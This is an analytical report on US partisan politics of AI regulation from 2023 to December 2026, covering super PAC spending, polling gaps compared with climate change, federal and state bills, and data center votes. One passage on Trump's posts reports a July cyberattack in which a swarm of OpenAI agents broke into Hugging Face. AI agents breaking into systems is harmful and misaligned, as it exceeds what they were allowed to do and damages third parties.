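| Molly White | AI super PACs in 68 congressional races | $79 million |
| Bloomberg | Leading the Future | At least $54 million |
| Bloomberg, from the group's own numbers | Public First | More than $63 million |

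Transformer and White rely on campaign finance records for federal races. The networks' own totals may include other work, such as the more than $2 million that Leading the Future spent on the Florida governor's race. Surprisingly, supporters of stricter rules spent more than their opponents in every count. The totals in Transformer's tracker, which includes smaller allies, were $44.4 million for supporters and $27.9 million for opponents.

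But these networks handled only part of the industry's political money. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports total contributions of $116 million from Andreessen and Horowitz and $50 million from the Brockmans, in each case mostly to Republicans. Citation Needed's *Beneficiaries*, a page from White's tracker, lists $183 million from crypto and AI donors under Trump's name, compared with $75 million for Leading the Future. Musk spent more than $445 million on the midterms, several times as much as both networks together.

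Groups promoting AI, including Leading the Future, also favoured Republicans, though by a smaller margin. They had spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats, according to *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026). The Republican share, 63%, happens to equal the oil and gas industry's in 1990.

### The Bores primary

The networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly who had co-written the RAISE Act, a state law that regulates frontier AI developers. He ran for Congress in a Manhattan district so Democratic that the primary would decide the seat. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million in his support. Sledge puts the combined total somewhat lower, at $21.3 million.

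Bores lost in June, so Leading the Future could claim to have punished someone who had written strict rules. The result is poor evidence that voters disliked his position, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. It also does not show that the side with more money wins, since the two networks together spent nearly twice as much supporting Bores as opposing him.

Leading the Future also lost some of its support because of the fight. OpenAI's employees objected strongly, and Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million. In October the investor Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic funder, said through a spokesman that he would not donate again. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

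Owners of frontier developers cannot ignore their staff as easily as a donor in another industry might, because skilled AI researchers can leave for a rival. Some employees are also wealthy. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* reports that AI employees made unusually large donations directly to campaigns, and that Anthropic's staff favoured candidates such as Bores who wanted stricter rules.

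### What happened in November

Both networks spent little on close general elections. Sledge calculated in late October that 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested November races. Leading the Future preferred primaries because it thought money there did more to make candidates known and shape their views on AI, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, a summary of a TechCrunch article.

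According to Bloomberg, 41 of the 48 candidates for Congress that Leading the Future backed won, with two races still undecided. Ten of the 17 candidates that Public First backed won. These rates differ mostly because of whom each group picked. Many of Leading the Future's candidates had safe seats, and it lost all three competitive general election races that Gage lists.

The most expensive of the three races was for the Senate in South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Darline Graham, the Republican incumbent, lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Estimates of what the network and a closely linked super PAC spent on Graham range from $3.2 million in Transformer's tracker to $4.8 million in press reports.

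In such defeats, the candidate's party evidently mattered more than which network had paid for the advertisements. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that night, and voters were angry about the cost of living and a war with Iran, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*. Public First backed candidates in both parties for the same reason, and its Democrats in competitive races won while its Republicans mostly lost.

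Curi (2026), in *Three questions that will define AI's political power*, notes that both networks' television and digital advertisements largely avoided AI. This also makes the results hard to interpret, because voters could not reward or punish a position they had not heard about.

Two newer groups did campaign on AI. Guardrails Alliance drew money from AI industry employees and teachers' unions, and Tomorrow Together had ties to Democratic campaigns. All ten candidates they opposed in November lost, but nine were Republicans, and a Democratic wave could explain their losses. It cannot explain the defeat of the tenth, Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles, but one race is not enough to show that the groups' message worked.

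Leading the Future also had trouble getting what it wanted from the winning candidates it had backed. Byron Donalds, its Republican choice for governor of Florida, publicly supported state AI rules. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. This resembles the earlier finding that oil donations tended to follow politicians' votes rather than noticeably change them.

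The network may not need to change many votes. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". The same threshold helped opponents of Waxman-Markey. Leading the Future still has just over $20 million and plans to take part in the 2028 elections. Some politicians may avoid AI policy for fear that the network will spend against them, and spending records would not show that effect.

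### Company leaders who asked for a slower pace

On September 12, 2026, weeks before the election, Dario Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate how fast it develops new models, and that governments cooperate across borders. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did. The news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed and promised to match this commitment, and that Musk wrote "Dario is right". But Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that the whole industry did not need to slow down.

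OpenAI had called for mandatory national safety rules a few days earlier, though its president had helped fund the main campaign against state rules. These positions are partly compatible, because a national law could be mandatory and still weaker than the state laws it replaced. But they show that a company's public statements and its leaders' donations can give politicians very different impressions.

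The nearest counterpart in climate politics is the US Climate Action Partnership, whose members asked for a cap on emissions in 2007. By then the industry had been organizing against limits for 18 years. In AI, companies were funding both sides within months of the first large super PAC. Amodei and Altman also went further than most energy executives had by asking to slow their own companies' main work.

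Sceptics see self-interest in these requests. Leading the Future's backers argue that regulation entrenches large companies. Suppose a safety rule costs every developer $20 million a year. A company with $50 billion in revenue could easily afford it, but a start-up with $10 million would have to close. Frontier developers would also have the expertise to shape any rules on AI, which could lead to what economists call *regulatory capture*, where an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. A coordinated slowdown could also preserve the lead of whoever was ahead when it began. A company that offers to slow down only if its rivals also slow down gives up nothing until they agree.

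Whether AI rules hurt start-ups depends on how lawmakers write them. Biden's order applied only to the most powerful models, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI, which Anthropic endorsed, places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Rules like these cost large companies more than their small rivals. Investors in start-ups also have their own interests, so their warnings about regulatory capture deserve the same suspicion as Anthropic's warnings about danger.

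The other objections are harder to answer. Outside evaluators would make a company's promises easier to check, but they could not hold back a new model unless somebody gave them that power. No one can yet tell whether a company's request for coordination is sincere or merely convenient. A company would give better evidence of sincerity if it kept supporting a rule after it had delayed one of the company's own products and let a rival overtake it.

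Whether an industry is sincere in supporting regulation matters less for predicting partisanship than it might seem. DuPont expected to profit from limits on CFCs, but its support still made it easier for politicians of both parties to accept them. A Republican who wants AI rules can point to AI executives who say they want them too. Republicans who supported limits on carbon had few such allies in the oil industry.

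### How far the fossil fuel pattern fits

The fight over AI regulation resembles the climate fight in some ways. Wealthy owners who dislike regulation now give mostly to Republicans, and they organized soon after governments began to propose binding rules. The Global Climate Coalition warned about economic damage and insisted that developing countries accept the same limits, and Leading the Future's supporters similarly warn about lost innovation and competition from China.

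The November results created another similarity to climate politics, which neither network intended. Public First sought support in both parties, but most of the Republicans it backed lost. Its new allies in Congress include Democrats such as Scott Wiener, who wrote California's law, and Manny Rutinel, who sponsored Colorado's. Some Republicans also won with its support, including Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska and Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah. If such Republicans remain few, AI safety could come to look like a Democratic cause simply because most of its supporters in office are Democrats, much as opposition to climate policy became more Republican when the party won seats in coal and oil states.

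The differences are at least as important. The AI industry funds both sides, its employees still favour Democrats, and the heads of its leading companies publicly say the danger is real. Unlike a coal or oil producer, a frontier developer can hope to keep selling its product under strict rules, so it has less reason to fight every limit.

Technology donors have also changed sides much faster than the oil industry did. Democrats will control the House from January 2027, and some of the industry had begun preparing for that well before the election. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Seeks to Bolster Democratic Ties Ahead of 2026 Election* (2025) describes an effort by the Chamber of Progress, a trade group that Apple and Google help fund, to repair relations with the party. Conway has started another such effort. Fortune (2026) lists Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, among the billionaires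 who stayed with the Democrats. If other owners return to the party, both parties will depend on technology money, which could keep AI risk from dividing them. That dependence could also make both reluctant to regulate the companies that fund their campaigns.

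## Party leaders and voters on AI, 2023 to December 2026

Many voters hear what their party's leaders think about an issue, but few know who pays for political advertising. Leaders' statements probably helped start the split among voters over climate change. In 2023, leading senators of both parties said similar things about AI risk. But on September 14, 2026, Donald Trump called the danger a hoax and compared it to climate change.

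### Warnings from both parties

In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI testified before a Senate subcommittee led by Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley of Missouri, its senior Republican. Altman said the technology could go badly wrong and asked the government to license the most powerful models. Blumenthal and Hawley later published a joint outline for a law. That September, two Democratic and two Republican senators invited technology executives and their critics to a private forum. Voters who took cues from these senators would have seen little difference between the parties, as in 1988, when both presidential candidates promised to act on the greenhouse effect.

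The parties' leaders first clearly differed on AI in January 2025, when Trump repealed Joe Biden's AI order. Trump did not issue a fuller order of his own until June 2026, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026).

Some Republicans, including Hawley and Stephen Bannon, kept attacking AI companies. Bannon's podcast reaches many of the president's most committed supporters. On September 15, 2026, he and Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, headlined a forum in Washington called the Pro-Human Assembly. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes Sanders's complaint that "a handful of the richest people in the world" were making nearly all the decisions about AI. Bannon disagreed with Sanders about most other subjects but had said similar things about technology donors.

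### The "Hoax Buster" posts

Trump wrote his posts the day before the forum. Two days earlier, Dario Amodei had published his call for slower development, which Altman and Elon Musk endorsed. Amodei cited a July cyberattack in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Trump replied that the idea of AI destroying humanity was a hoax and that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

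Basu (2026) notes in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Trump grouped warnings about AI with climate change, the Russia investigation and his two impeachments, and accused Democrats of stoking the panic. A Republican who knew nothing about AI could now associate the warnings with things the party already rejected. No president had given Republicans such a cue in the first years of the climate debate. George H. W. Bush resisted binding limits on emissions, but he signed a climate treaty and did not call warming a hoax.

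Trump gave two reasons for distrusting the warnings. He said that a slowdown would let China overtake the United States, and that no industry's leaders had ever asked for rules that could bankrupt them. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, also thought the alarm was excessive. That Monday, Huang took a call from Trump on stage at a technology conference, and Trump assured the audience over speakerphone that robots would not take over.

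The argument about China is a serious objection to slowing down, but it is irrelevant to whether AI is dangerous. Trump concluded from the drawbacks of slowing down that there was no problem, a pattern Campbell and Kay called solution aversion. His second argument can also support the opposite conclusion, since executives who ask for rules that would hurt their own companies may be sincerely worried.

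David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, explained the executives' behaviour differently. He and his co-hosts on the podcast *All-In* suggested that the backlash was a "psyop", a coordinated attempt to manipulate opinion. They linked it to the coming election and to competition from open-source models, which anyone can download. AI companies do have reasons to want rules that burden open-source competitors. But the attack on Hugging Face was real, and Musk, one of the Republican Party's largest donors, had little reason to help Democrats win.

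Trump's position was less consistent than the word "hoax" suggests, because he also claimed that his administration had already stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things, which implies that it needed stopping. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, had also avoided dismissing the executives. According to Salon, he suggested the day before the posts that they and Trump "go in a big room, close the door and sort this out".

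Trump and the heads of six technology companies met on September 29 and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. NDTV Profit reported that the accord commits Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI to internal controls and outside auditors. Nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding". The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that he also called it a "constitution" under which the companies would police themselves.

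In just over two weeks, Republican voters heard both that the danger was a hoax and that the president had brought it under control. Either message gave them a reason to worry less. But the second makes it easier for a Republican politician to argue for stricter rules, because the companies might break their promises.

Conservative media were divided over Trump's position. *All-In* backed him, while Bannon appeared with Sanders the next day. *Poll* (2026), a story on the conservative news site The Blaze, described right and left as having "the same fear" about AI, but added that believing in a danger does not make it real. These examples don't show which side conservative audiences heard more often.

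### Billionaires and data centers

Democrats had their own reasons to talk about AI. Several of the industry's richest owners had paid for Republican campaigns, and many voters disliked the data centers that AI companies were building. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), Democrats who made data centers central to winning campaigns included Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio, and Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship of Texas.

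Opposition to data centers is mostly about local effects rather than AI risk. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that Americans opposed having a data center in their community by 65% to 24%. Of the opponents, 72% cited electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. Some Democrats went further, including Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who wanted mandatory safeguards and testing before companies went ahead.

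In CBS News's exit poll, over half of voters said data centers were a major factor in their vote. Most voters who opposed having one nearby chose Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed having one nearby, but they still voted mainly for Republicans. So the parties' voters largely agreed about data centers, even where the candidates made them a campaign issue.

The exit poll cannot show how many votes the issue changed. People who disliked data centers may have preferred Democrats anyway, because of prices or the war with Iran. CBS News (2026) calls the election a referendum on Trump, with the economy as his main weakness.

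Attacking billionaires could also make AI risk more partisan, just as adding health care and guaranteed jobs to a climate plan gave conservatives more to object to. A Republican who fears rogue AI may not want to join a campaign against his own party's donors. But distrust of the industry extends well beyond the Democratic Party. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a second release published on September 30, found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

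### What voters told pollsters

In 2023 Republicans were at least as worried about AI as Democrats. i24NEWS's *Majority of Americans fear AI puts humanity’s future at risk* describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll from that May in which 70% of Trump voters were worried, compared with 60% of Biden voters. Evangelicals were more likely than other Christians to agree strongly that AI was a risk to humanity (32% compared with 24%). WIOD's *Poll* (2023) reports an August YouGov survey with almost no gap between the parties.

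By March 2026, six months before Trump's posts, Democrats had become clearly more negative about AI than Republicans. Newsmax's *Poll* (2026) gives the figures from an NBC News survey, and Quinnipiac found a gap of similar size. Later results by party are in University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), and Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), which reports the AP-NORC poll. The Blaze describes a Politico poll by Public First, a London research firm with the same name as the campaign network. Navigator Research, a pollster aligned with Democrats, published *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

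In the table, a negative gap means that more Republicans gave the answer. The Reuters/Ipsos and Politico rows sort people by their last presidential vote instead of by party.

| Poll | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos, May 2023 | Worried that AI could threaten humanity's future | 60% | 70% | −10 |
| YouGov, August 2023 | AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race | 75% | 78% | −3 |
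| NBC News, February 27 – March 3, 2026 | Negative view of AI | 56% | 33% | 23 |
| Quinnipiac, March 19–23, 2026 | Very concerned about AI | 49% | 28% | 21 |
| University of Wisconsin, July 2026 | AI is at least somewhat risky for society | 85% | 84% | 1 |
| Politico, September 13–15, 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 72% | 61% | 11 |
| Economist/YouGov, September 18–21, 2026 | AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 |
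| AP-NORC, September 24–28, 2026 | AI is developing too quickly | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| Navigator, October 2026 | Want more regulation of AI | 74% | 61% | 13 |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, October 2026 | High risk of human extinction | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| | AI is bad for society | 63% | 47% | 16 |

The size of the gap between the parties depends heavily on which answers are counted. In Quinnipiac's March poll, the parties were 21 points apart on being "very concerned". Adding those who were "somewhat concerned" gives 89% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans, a gap of 11 points. This probably explains why the Wisconsin researchers called AI "a relatively nonpartisan issue" in the same year, since they counted everyone who saw at least some risk, which was nearly all respondents.

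The gap between the parties also depends on which risk a poll asks about. In the ABC News poll, 66% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans saw a high risk that AI would increase economic inequality, a gap of 30 points. The gap was 13 points on the risk of people losing the ability to make decisions without AI, which majorities of both parties rated as high. The parties disagreed about inequality before AI, so Democrats' answers may partly reflect their general view of the economy.

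Neither party has persuaded voters that it can handle AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democratic Party more on AI, 21% the Republican Party, and 39% neither. Only about half of each party's own supporters thought their side would do better, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. Some of this is general dissatisfaction with the parties. In NBC's exit poll, 43% of voters viewed Democrats favourably and 38% viewed Republicans favourably, according to The Blaze's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026).

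### Did Republicans follow Trump?

Trump's posts came on a single day, which should make their effect easier to find than the gradual effect of Al Gore's speeches. A good test would compare Republicans' and Democrats' answers to the same question before and after that day. Quinnipiac asked in March and September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. Nationally, 55% expected more harm in March and 53% in September, compared with 44% in April 2025, so most of the growth in pessimism came before Trump's posts.

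A national figure can easily hide a change in one party. If Republicans are about 30% of adults, a 10-point fall among them would lower the national share by only 3 points, which is within the polls' margins of error. An equal rise among Democrats could cancel that drop.

Navigator's question about regulation is slightly stronger evidence. National support for more regulation rose from 60% in December 2025 to 66% in October 2026. If Republicans made up 40% of Navigator's sample and their support fell by 10 points, everyone else's must have risen by about 17. This is possible but unlikely. However, Republicans' support could have risen until the summer and then dropped after the posts, and two polls ten months apart would not show it.

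Comparing different polls also gives little sign of a shift. In March, 28% of Republicans told Quinnipiac they were very concerned about AI. A few days after the posts, 29% told YouGov that its risks were very serious. The gaps between the parties were 21 points in the first poll and 24 in the second. The questions were different, and with about 400 people from each party in the March poll, the margin of error on its gap would be roughly 8 points. This comparison could therefore have missed a modest response to Trump, but probably not a collapse like the one in Republican support for the Green New Deal.

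Many Republicans disagreed with President Trump about AI. Ten days or more after he called the danger a hoax, 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too quickly, and similar shares of both parties wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority. 31% of adults approved of how Trump was handling AI. His overall approval was 38% in CNN's exit poll, which covered voters rather than all adults.

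These polls ended within weeks of the posts, and party cues can take longer than that to change voters' opinions. One burst of posts followed by a ceremony with AI executives is also a weaker cue than a message that every party leader repeats.

The posts cannot explain why the parties differed, because the gap was already there in March. Sometime between August 2023 and that March, Republicans went from being slightly more worried than Democrats to being much less worried. Comparing the Reuters/Ipsos poll of 2023 with the Politico poll of 2026 suggests that worry fell by 9 points among Trump's voters and rose by 12 among his opponents' voters. These figures are only a rough guide, because the polls' questions differed and Trump's 2024 voters were not all the same people as his 2020 voters.

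The best direct evidence that opinion has shifted comes from Democrats. According to Common Dreams, about half of them were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment in 2025, and about two-thirds were by September 2026, compared with about 4 in 10 Republicans. This worry is different from AI risk, but the shift fits the idea that voters react against the other party's leaders, with Democrats growing more hostile to AI as Trump and his donors embraced it.

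Another possibility is that people worry more about a powerful technology when the other party holds the White House. Republicans were more worried about AI under Biden, and Democrats were more worried under Trump. Gallup has found the same pattern in whether Americans think the environment is improving. If this is the main cause, the gap over AI should narrow or reverse under the next Democratic president. The gap in worry about climate change has never reversed under a president of either party.

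### AI's gaps beside the climate figures

The table pairs each climate question with the most similar question about AI. Gallup's best-known partisan gaps on climate change, for 2000 and 2017, are based on people who chose either of the top two levels of worry, so comparing them with the partisan gap in the share "very concerned" about AI would be misleading.

| Kind of answer | Gap on climate change (points) | Gap on AI (points) |
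|---|---|---|
| Top two levels of worry or concern | 14 in 2000, 49 in 2017 | 11 in March 2026 |
| Top level only | 34 on average in 2009–2016, 62 in 2025 | 21 in March 2026 |
| Serious threat in own lifetime (climate) or high risk of extinction (AI) | 15 in 1997, 21 in 2008, 56 in 2026 | 16 in October 2026 |

On this comparison, AI in 2026 looks roughly like climate change around the time of the Kyoto Protocol. The shares behind the last row are also close. For climate change in 1997, they were 36% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans, and for AI in 2026, they were 40% and 24%.

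The climate and AI figures are less comparable than they look. Extinction is a far more extreme outcome than a serious threat, and people who tell Quinnipiac they are concerned about AI may be thinking of their jobs. The partisan gap also opened faster on AI, going from slightly negative to about 11 points in three years, while the gap on climate change took about a decade to reach 14 points. The parties were already much further apart when the AI gap opened.

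Majorities of both parties still agree on regulation. Besides Navigator's 74% and 61%, a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans favoured stricter rules. Voters also seem willing to accept slower development in return for safety. In September, 86% told Quinnipiac that AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% disagreed. Even if everyone who disagreed was a Republican, they would make up only about a third of the party's supporters.

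Climate policy once had similar support. Before the Kyoto campaign of 1997, more than eight in ten strong supporters of each party wanted limits on air pollution from businesses. Most had not yet heard their party's leaders attack a particular treaty or bill, or learned what it might cost them. Republicans who want stricter rules for AI have at least heard the president reject the idea, and most of them still wanted stricter rules in the weeks that followed.

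## Remedies for AI risk and the coalitions behind them, 2023 to December 2026

Polls that find both parties in favour of stricter AI rules rarely include what those rules would cost. The climate bills that divided the parties would have raised energy costs for nearly everyone, whereas most AI safety bills would impose costs on only a few companies. *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by a climate campaigner, contrasts the billions of emitters behind climate change with the handful of companies that build advanced AI. If cost drove Republicans away from climate policy, cheaper AI remedies should attract more Republican sponsors.

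### From paperwork to a pause

The table ranks the main proposals roughly by how much they would burden companies. Many of the examples come from *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey of bills by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

| Remedy | Who would pay | Example | Republican backers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and incident reports | Frontier developers, mostly in staff time | FRONTIER Act | Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin, Erin Houchin |
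| Outside audits | Frontier developers, in fees and access | FRONTIER Act | The same three |
| Liability for hacking by AI agents | Developers and operators, in damages | AI Agent Accountability Act | Josh Hawley |
| Shutdown switches | Developers, and their customers during a shutdown | John Kennedy's bill | Kennedy |
| Licensing | Developers, through delay | Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's 2023 outline | Hawley |
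| Limits on computing power | Chipmakers and Chinese buyers | AI OVERWATCH Act | Speaker Mike Johnson, for chip limits in general |
| A pause | Developers, investors and users | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | None named |

The FRONTIER Act is the most developed of these bills. Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on July 23, 2026, with two more sponsors from each party (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). It covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, which few companies can afford. Franklin, a Florida Republican, recommended the bill because of this limit, saying that not every developer needed the same regulation (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules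 for advanced AI* (2026)).

The bill would also give the commerce secretary a much stronger power, to order a developer to stop building, selling or even internally using a frontier model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order. Fines could reach $10 million per violation per day, or about 7% of daily revenue for a company with $50 billion in annual revenue.

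Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wanted companies rather than the government to control the "kill switch". In September he said that any broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress' AI safety window is closing*). An alternative from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, would let the secretary of homeland security order a shutdown after certain disasters.

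The proposals with the highest economic cost have come from the left. In September 2026 Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced a bill to ban the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency existed. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, plans a bill to ban self-improving models until federal safeguards are in place. The law firm Crowell & Moring mentions bipartisan interest in banning superintelligence but names no Republican sponsor. A pause would also affect people outside the industry, because many people's retirement savings depend on the share prices of large technology companies.

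This pattern fits the idea that cost deters Republicans, though Sanders's name alone might deter them. Sponsoring a bill also commits a politician to very little. Republican support in the Senate for a cap on emissions disappeared once the cap could have become law. Congress has not voted on the FRONTIER Act.

### Who gets to write the rules

Most recorded votes so far have been about *preemption*, a federal law's power to override state laws on the same subject. In 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year ban on state AI laws to the budget bill that also cut clean energy credits. The Senate voted 99–1 on July 1 to remove the ban (Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026)).

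Like the 95–0 vote before Kyoto, this result hid a good deal of disagreement. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who had promoted the ban, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. Senators of both parties rejected this ban, but some of them still wanted a national standard that would override state laws.

Donald Trump then tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. In Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025, he directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court and denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that a president has no authority to cancel state laws (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)). Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one while Musk's company xAI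 and the Justice Department were suing over the original.

Laws aimed at frontier developers have come from Democratic states. California and New York have both enacted one, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that a similar bill passed in Illinois. Connecticut's Democratic governor signed a broad AI law in 2026, although a trade group had asked for a veto. Republican states have usually regulated uses of AI instead. Texas, for example, passed a law in 2025 against AI systems designed to encourage self-harm or crime.

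Utah came closest to being an exception. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator and former Google employee, wrote a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans, report incidents within 15 days and let whistleblowers sue. A House committee approved it without dissent. In February 2026 the White House told the state Senate's Republican leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)).

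In June Fiefia challenged a sitting Republican state senator in a primary and won by 69.5% to 30.5%. Bob Inglis, by contrast, lost his primary by almost the same margin after accepting climate science. But Fiefia's win was in a single state legislative primary, and other issues may have decided it. It shows only that a Republican could defy the White House on AI and still win.

The argument over preemption has also changed the FRONTIER Act in Congress. An earlier draft from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would have blocked many state AI laws for three years, and 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze. The July bill was narrower and would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers only for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports.

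On November 19, after Democrats had won the midterms, Trahan released an outline that switched to *floor preemption*, which overrides only the state laws that are weaker than the federal one. If the federal law gave developers 30 days to report an incident, Utah could impose Fiefia's 15-day deadline, which the July version would have blocked, but another state could not allow 60 days. Deciding which law is weaker is harder when a state's law is stricter in some respects and looser in others, for instance if it requires faster reports from fewer companies.

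Technology companies object that a floor would not give them the single rulebook they want. Their trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, estimates that full preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Almost all of this, about $561 billion, depends on its economist's assumption that faster adoption of AI would bring in extra tax revenue. The group argues more convincingly that small companies struggle most with conflicting rules. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, adds that one large state's rules on developing models could in effect bind the whole country.

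Democrats will have at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in January 2027, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They will need four Republican senators to end debate on most bills, and then Trump's signature. Overriding a veto would take at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans if every member voted. Democrats can hold hearings without Republican support, and they plan to investigate how AI companies disclose safety incidents and how the administration handled chip exports.

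Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes by the end of November. Her new version would protect stronger state laws and add audits for AI systems that help build their successors, and Democrats may like both changes. But if Republicans vote against the bill because it would not preempt those state laws, voters may see only that Democrats proposed a safety bill and Republicans opposed it. They might then conclude that the parties disagree about the danger of AI, when the dispute was about preemption.

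Some cooperation between the parties continues. George Whitesides and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, have started an AI safety caucus with more than two dozen House members. But Fiefia and the head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center both told a conference on December 1 that they did not expect a comprehensive federal law within a year (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). States may act sooner, since Democrats took full control of six more in November. If most new state laws come from Democrats, Republicans will have a stronger reason to favour federal preemption.

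### Data centers as the regional interest

The AI industry's clearest regional effects come from data centers. Neighbors worry about noise, water, the loss of farmland and, above all, electricity prices. Suppose a utility spends $300 million on power lines for a data center and has 500,000 other customers. If those customers, rather than the data center, cover the whole cost, each pays $600.

Making data centers pay is popular in both parties. In September 2026 the House voted 417–3 for a bill telling state regulators to consider requiring this of data centers above 100 megawatts. Senate Democrats blocked it. Representative Nanette Barragán, a California Democrat who supported the bill, had called it only "a first step" (Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026)). In November the Senate voted 73–25 to take up a bill from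 Shelley Moore Capito, a Republican from coal-producing West Virginia. Her bill includes protections for electricity customers.

On November 3, local voters went further and favoured limits on data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, either by approving limits or by rejecting projects or statements of support. The table groups the 40 results reported in *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026).

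| What voters did | Measures |
|---|---|
| Banned data centers completely | 5 |
| Banned some, such as those above a certain size | 12 |
| Paused construction for six months | 3 |
| Added zoning, voter approval or financial requirements | 5 |
| Refused to approve a particular site or project | 6 |
| Expressed opposition in a non-binding vote | 9 |

The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a new review process for large developments. Only towns in California, Florida and Ohio passed complete bans on data centers, but some headlines exaggerated the results, such as The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026).

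Cato cautions against reading too much into the count, because 21 of the 40 results came from Ohio and the restrictions varied widely. Four of the Ohio measures concerned separate pieces of land in the city of Wilmington. Cato also notes that voters ranked AI and data centers near the bottom of their concerns. The towns were not a random sample either. Citizens rather than officials proposed more than half of the measures, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), so many votes took place where opponents had already organized. The results are good evidence that opposition can win in many kinds of places, but they do not measure national opinion.

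Data centers also bring investment, construction work and tax revenue. Trump said communities that refused them would end up "backwards and poor" (FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026)). Cato worries that the money will go abroad, and cites Google's plan to spend $15 billion in Malaysia. How much a town gains depends partly on the tax breaks it offers. Voters in Perry, Ohio, required developers of the largest data centers to give the community financial guarantees if they want tax breaks.

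Coal and oil districts had much more to lose from climate policy, because local shops, schools and pensions already depended on miners' wages. A town that rejects a data center gives up only a possible gain, and a finished data center employs far fewer people than it takes to build one. This helps explain why no bloc of "data center Democrats" or Republicans has defended the industry the way Robert Byrd defended coal.

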